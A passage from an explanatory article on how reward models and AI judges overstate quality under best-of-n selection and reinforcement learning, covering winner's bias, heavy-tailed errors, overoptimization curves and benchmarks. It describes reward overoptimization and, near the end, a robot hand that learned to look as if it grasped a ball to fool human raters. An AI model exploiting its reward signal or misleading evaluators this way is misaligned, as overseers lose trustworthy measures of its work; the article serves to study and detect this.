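Landesberg and Narayan assume that a calibration learned from one system's outputs also holds for others. With GPT-5's labels for 5% of the data, their method ranked 99% of pairs of systems as GPT-5 did, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, though it might not reproduce a human ranking as well. They check the assumption by labelling a small sample from each new system. The calibration held for three other systems, but it gave the deliberately unhelpful one a score 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, which the check detected. A developer who skips the check needs fewer labels but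 has no protection against a new system that the judge rates higher than people would.

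## Reward models: what happens when selection becomes stronger

A validation study usually measures a judge's correlation with human raters on ordinary outputs, but strong selection picks outputs with unusually high scores. When a judge picks the best of 1,000 outputs, its choice scores in about the top 0.1%. A validation sample of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of containing none that score that high.

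This matters most for reward models. A reward model gives each output a single number, the reward, and developers train it on pairs of outputs to predict which one people prefer. Scoring an output takes little compute, so developers can use a reward model to choose among thousands. They also use reward models to train other models, and this training can select for high scores even more strongly.

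### How much the winning score overstates quality

Suppose people's scores for the answers to a prompt average 6 out of 10, with an SD of 1.2. The judge's scores have the same average and SD, its errors are normal, and its correlation with people's scores (r) is 0.3. If the judge picks the best of 100 answers, its score for the winner is on average 2.5 SD above the mean, or 9.0. By the gain formula, people would rate that answer only 0.75 SD above the mean on average, or 6.9.

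A developer who treats the winning score of 9.0 as a human rating expects to gain 3 points over a random answer but gains only 0.9. That smaller gain is still real, and it grows when there are more answers to choose from. With 1,000 answers, the winning score rises to 9.9 and the human rating to 7.2.

Selection causes the overstatement because, among answers of similar quality, the one with the largest error in its favor gets the highest score. The normal model gives a simple correction. When judge scores and human ratings have the same mean and SD, the winner's expected human rating is the mean plus r times how far its judge score is above the mean, here 6 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 6.9.

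Selecting whole systems inflates the winner's score in the same way. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits on how large the effect can be. If M systems have unbiased scores with independent errors, and V is the sum of the error variances, the winner's score exceeds the best system's true value on average by at most

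$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{2M}}\,\sqrt{V}$$

They also measured the effect on eight configurations of one language model, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When each configuration answered its own set of eight questions, the winner's measured accuracy was on average 18.9 percentage points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. It was even further above the winner's own true accuracy, by 21.4 points, because the winner often wasn't the best configuration. This gap fell to 3.5 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, partly because each configuration answered eight times as many questions.

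Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes this inflation. Running a judge again on the same output mostly doesn't, because many of a judge's errors repeat from run to run, as LLaMA-3-8B's did. To find out how good the selected output is, a developer needs a human rating or another measure that doesn't share the judge's errors.

### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors shrink the gain but never eliminate it. Rare, very large errors can do much more damage. Suppose a judge scores 99% of outputs perfectly. On the other 1% it malfunctions and gives a score that is unrelated to quality but at least 18 SD above the mean. A reward model could give scores this high, since its scores often have no fixed upper limit. Suppose also that an eighth of the malfunction scores exceed 36 SD, a sixty-fourth exceed 72 SD, and so on, with the share falling by a factor of eight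 each time the threshold doubles. This judge's correlation with quality is about 0.30.

If none of the n outputs causes a malfunction, the judge picks the best one. Otherwise it picks whichever malfunction has the highest score, and that output is of average quality on average. The expected gain is therefore

$$0.99^n \times m_n$$

where m<sub>n</sub> is the gain with a perfect judge. The table compares this judge with one that has the same correlation but normal errors, with gains in SDs of quality.

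| Outputs per prompt | Normal errors, r = 0.3 | Rare huge errors, r = 0.3 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 2.75 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 3.04 |

The judge that malfunctions is three times as useful as the other one when choosing among ten outputs, but almost worthless when choosing among 500, even though it gives the winner a higher score. A rank correlation wouldn't reveal the problem, since Spearman's correlation for this judge is 0.98. Pearson's r might not reveal it either, because a validation sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no malfunctions, in which case the measured correlation would be 1.00.

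Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let V be an output's true value and X the judge's error, independent of V. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, then

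$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \geq t] = E[V]$$

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, outputs with extremely high scores are no better on average than outputs chosen at random. If the tail of the error X is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and the true quality V has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as the score threshold t rises. The results differ because an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error when errors are heavy-tailed, but from some luck combined with some real quality when they are normal.

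Capping scores can help, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent the problem in training. If the judge in the example capped its scores at 2.5 SD and broke ties at random, its gain would level off at about 1.1 SD instead of vanishing.

The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for text with very high scores, but the best they found scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average. The chat model would produce that text with a probability of about e<sup>-1340</sup>, so no realistic best-of-n selection would encounter it.

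This is reassuring about moderate selection with those two models, but it is weaker evidence about their errors, because the researchers could observe only total scores and a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal failures that occur once in a million outputs. They also acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. If errors are independent, selection is never worse than random choice on average. But a judge that gives its highest scores to bad outputs, as the untrained judge of philosophical critiques sometimes did, can select outputs worse than average.

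### The 2022 overoptimization experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored those outputs with the gold model.

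As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers call this overoptimization. For best-of-n selection, the average gold score above its starting level fits the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model normally produces. It grows slowly, from 0.80 at n = 4 to 1.90 at n = 100, 2.43 at n = 1,000 and 3.16 at n = 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fit well.

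The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The value of n at the peak varies between proxies because α and β do. If a proxy's peak comes at n = 100, for example, the formula implies that 92% of the peak gain remains at n = 1,000 and 56% at n = 60,000, and that the gain reaches zero only at about 5 million outputs. Best-of-n selection therefore fails much more gradually on this curve than in the example with malfunctions.

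Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their performance degraded less under strong selection. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the outputs had little effect on where the peak occurred.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, and the gold score fell to -0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The gold scores for this one prompt don't follow the average curve, and the higher score for potholes than for the correct answer shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people.

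Normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because under the normal model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to produce high-reward outputs, gave a similar rise and fall, fitted by the curve d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d, which was used for best-of-n, fit those results about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than the exact formula.

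### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Developers usually validate reward models by their pairwise accuracy against human preferences. Under the normal model, accuracy determines r, and r determines the gain. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the gain in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model and varied their accuracy by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

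The measure of success was the gain from using the proxy divided by the gain from using the gold model, which for best-of-n selection is recovery. Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and at 0.64 for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Accuracy was therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could have quite different results. As selection became stronger, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, whose training data had 15% of its labels reversed.

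The second gold model was trained on labels that included errors, so its own quirks may explain some of the decline. All ten models also had the same origin, so their errors are probably more alike than those of a reward model and a person would be.

Which test pairs were most useful depended on how strong the selection was. For best-of-n, the best predictor was accuracy at telling middling outputs from bad ones. For PPO, which moves the model further towards high rewards, it was accuracy at telling the best outputs from middling ones. Testing with five outputs per prompt instead of two also improved the predictions slightly.

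### A good selector can be a poor teacher

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for training. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n selection, because a model that orders every pair correctly gives its highest score to the best of any n outputs.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on the size of the differences between scores. They train a model by making its outputs with above-average rewards more likely. If a reward model scores three outputs 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, their order may be perfect, but the training signal is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum. They also proved, for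 a simplified kind of model, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

In their experiments, another reward model supplied the true rewards. They made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. Training with this proxy improved the true reward more slowly than training with proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the trained model's outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a less accurate proxy did better than the true reward. But with longer training, the gains from inaccurate proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

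Pearson's r can't reveal low variance, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. (Multiplying every reward by a large constant isn't a simple fix, because it amplifies the noise in training too, and it didn't change the results in the researchers' preliminary tests.)

Results with many real reward models support the same conclusion. RewardBench 2 is a test in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of 113 reward models on this test and their results when each selected the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. They also used 17 of the models for PPO training, and the test predicted those results much less well. The table shows five of these 17. "Tulu" and "Llama" refer to the models from which the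 reward models were built, and the model that PPO trained was also a Tulu model.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, strongest | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, moderate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, weak | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their numbers aren't comparable. Before PPO, the model being trained scored 54.1. Training with the reward model that was best at selecting answers barely improved that score, while training with one that was much worse at selecting raised it by six points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a Llama reward model and the Tulu model being trained. Among well-matched reward models, very bad ones made the model worse, but all those with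 benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 gave nearly the same result.

The 0.87 correlation is good evidence that a benchmark can identify useful selectors at n = 16. But it is higher because the reward models varied widely in quality, and it doesn't show whether they would still work at n = 1,000.

### Which agreement measures predicted human preference

The experiments by Gao, Wen and Razin and their colleagues all used a model in place of people. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes Preference Proxy Evaluations, which used human votes instead. The researchers first measured how well reward models agreed with existing human votes on chatbot answers. They then had nine reward models each choose preferred answers from 16 candidates for each of 8,000 prompts. They trained nine copies of a Llama model on these choices and collected 12,190 new human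 votes on the copies' answers.

Pairwise accuracy on the original votes was the best predictor of how well people liked the trained models. A form of Pearson correlation and two measures of how confidently a reward model distinguishes chatbots had some predictive value. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost none. Those two measured how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots, so rank correlations may still be useful for measuring how well it ranks answers to one prompt.

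On difficult prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with only 56.6% of votes on pairs of answers, less than a simple length-based baseline (59.8%). The model trained on its choices scored 1173 in the new votes, about the same as the 1178 it scored before that training.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories also predicted the final human scores better than its average accuracy did. When the researchers gave most weight to weak categories, the correlation between accuracy and those scores reached 0.80. LMArena suggests that this is because training exploits any area in which the reward model is weak.

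With only nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true value as high as 0.66. The 0.80 is also the highest of many combinations that the researchers tried, so it is probably inflated, as the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be. Accuracy plausibly has an advantage over system-level rankings because training depends on choices between individual answers, but nine models are too few to determine how large that advantage is.

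### Rating the outputs that the judge selects

The most direct way to check a judge under strong selection is to have people rate the outputs it selects at several values of n. A developer could generate 64 outputs for each of 200 prompts and have the judge score them all. For each prompt, the developer keeps the highest-scoring output among the first 1, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then rate these outputs without knowing which n they came from. This takes at most 800 ratings, and usually fewer, because the same output is sometimes selected at more than one n.

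This test would distinguish the two judges from the earlier example, which both have a correlation of 0.3. With the judge that has normal errors, the average human rating should rise by 0.31 SD at n = 4, 0.53 at n = 16 and 0.70 at n = 64. With the judge that malfunctions, the gains would be 0.99, 1.50 and 1.23. If a developer uses 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about 0.1 SD, not counting noise in the ratings. That many prompts is enough to detect the drop from 1.50 to 1.23, but measuring the smaller rise from 0.53 to 0.70 precisely would take more.

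Rating selected outputs is efficient because selection concentrates the errors that matter. The second judge would malfunction on about two of 200 random outputs, which a developer might dismiss as outliers, but on about 95 of 200 outputs it selected at n = 64.

The ratings should extend to the largest n that the developer plans to use, since good results at 64 don't guarantee good results at 10,000. A developer who picks the n with the highest average rating should measure that average again on fresh prompts, because picking the highest tends to inflate it slightly. For reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to rate outputs from several stages of training. If the ratings start to fall, the developer can select less strongly or use the new ratings to retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with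 a fresh reward model, raises the final true reward by βd ln k.

Human ratings can fail under strong selection too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An output chosen from thousands may likewise look better than it is, so at high n it makes sense to give raters more time and to check facts, calculations and code directly.
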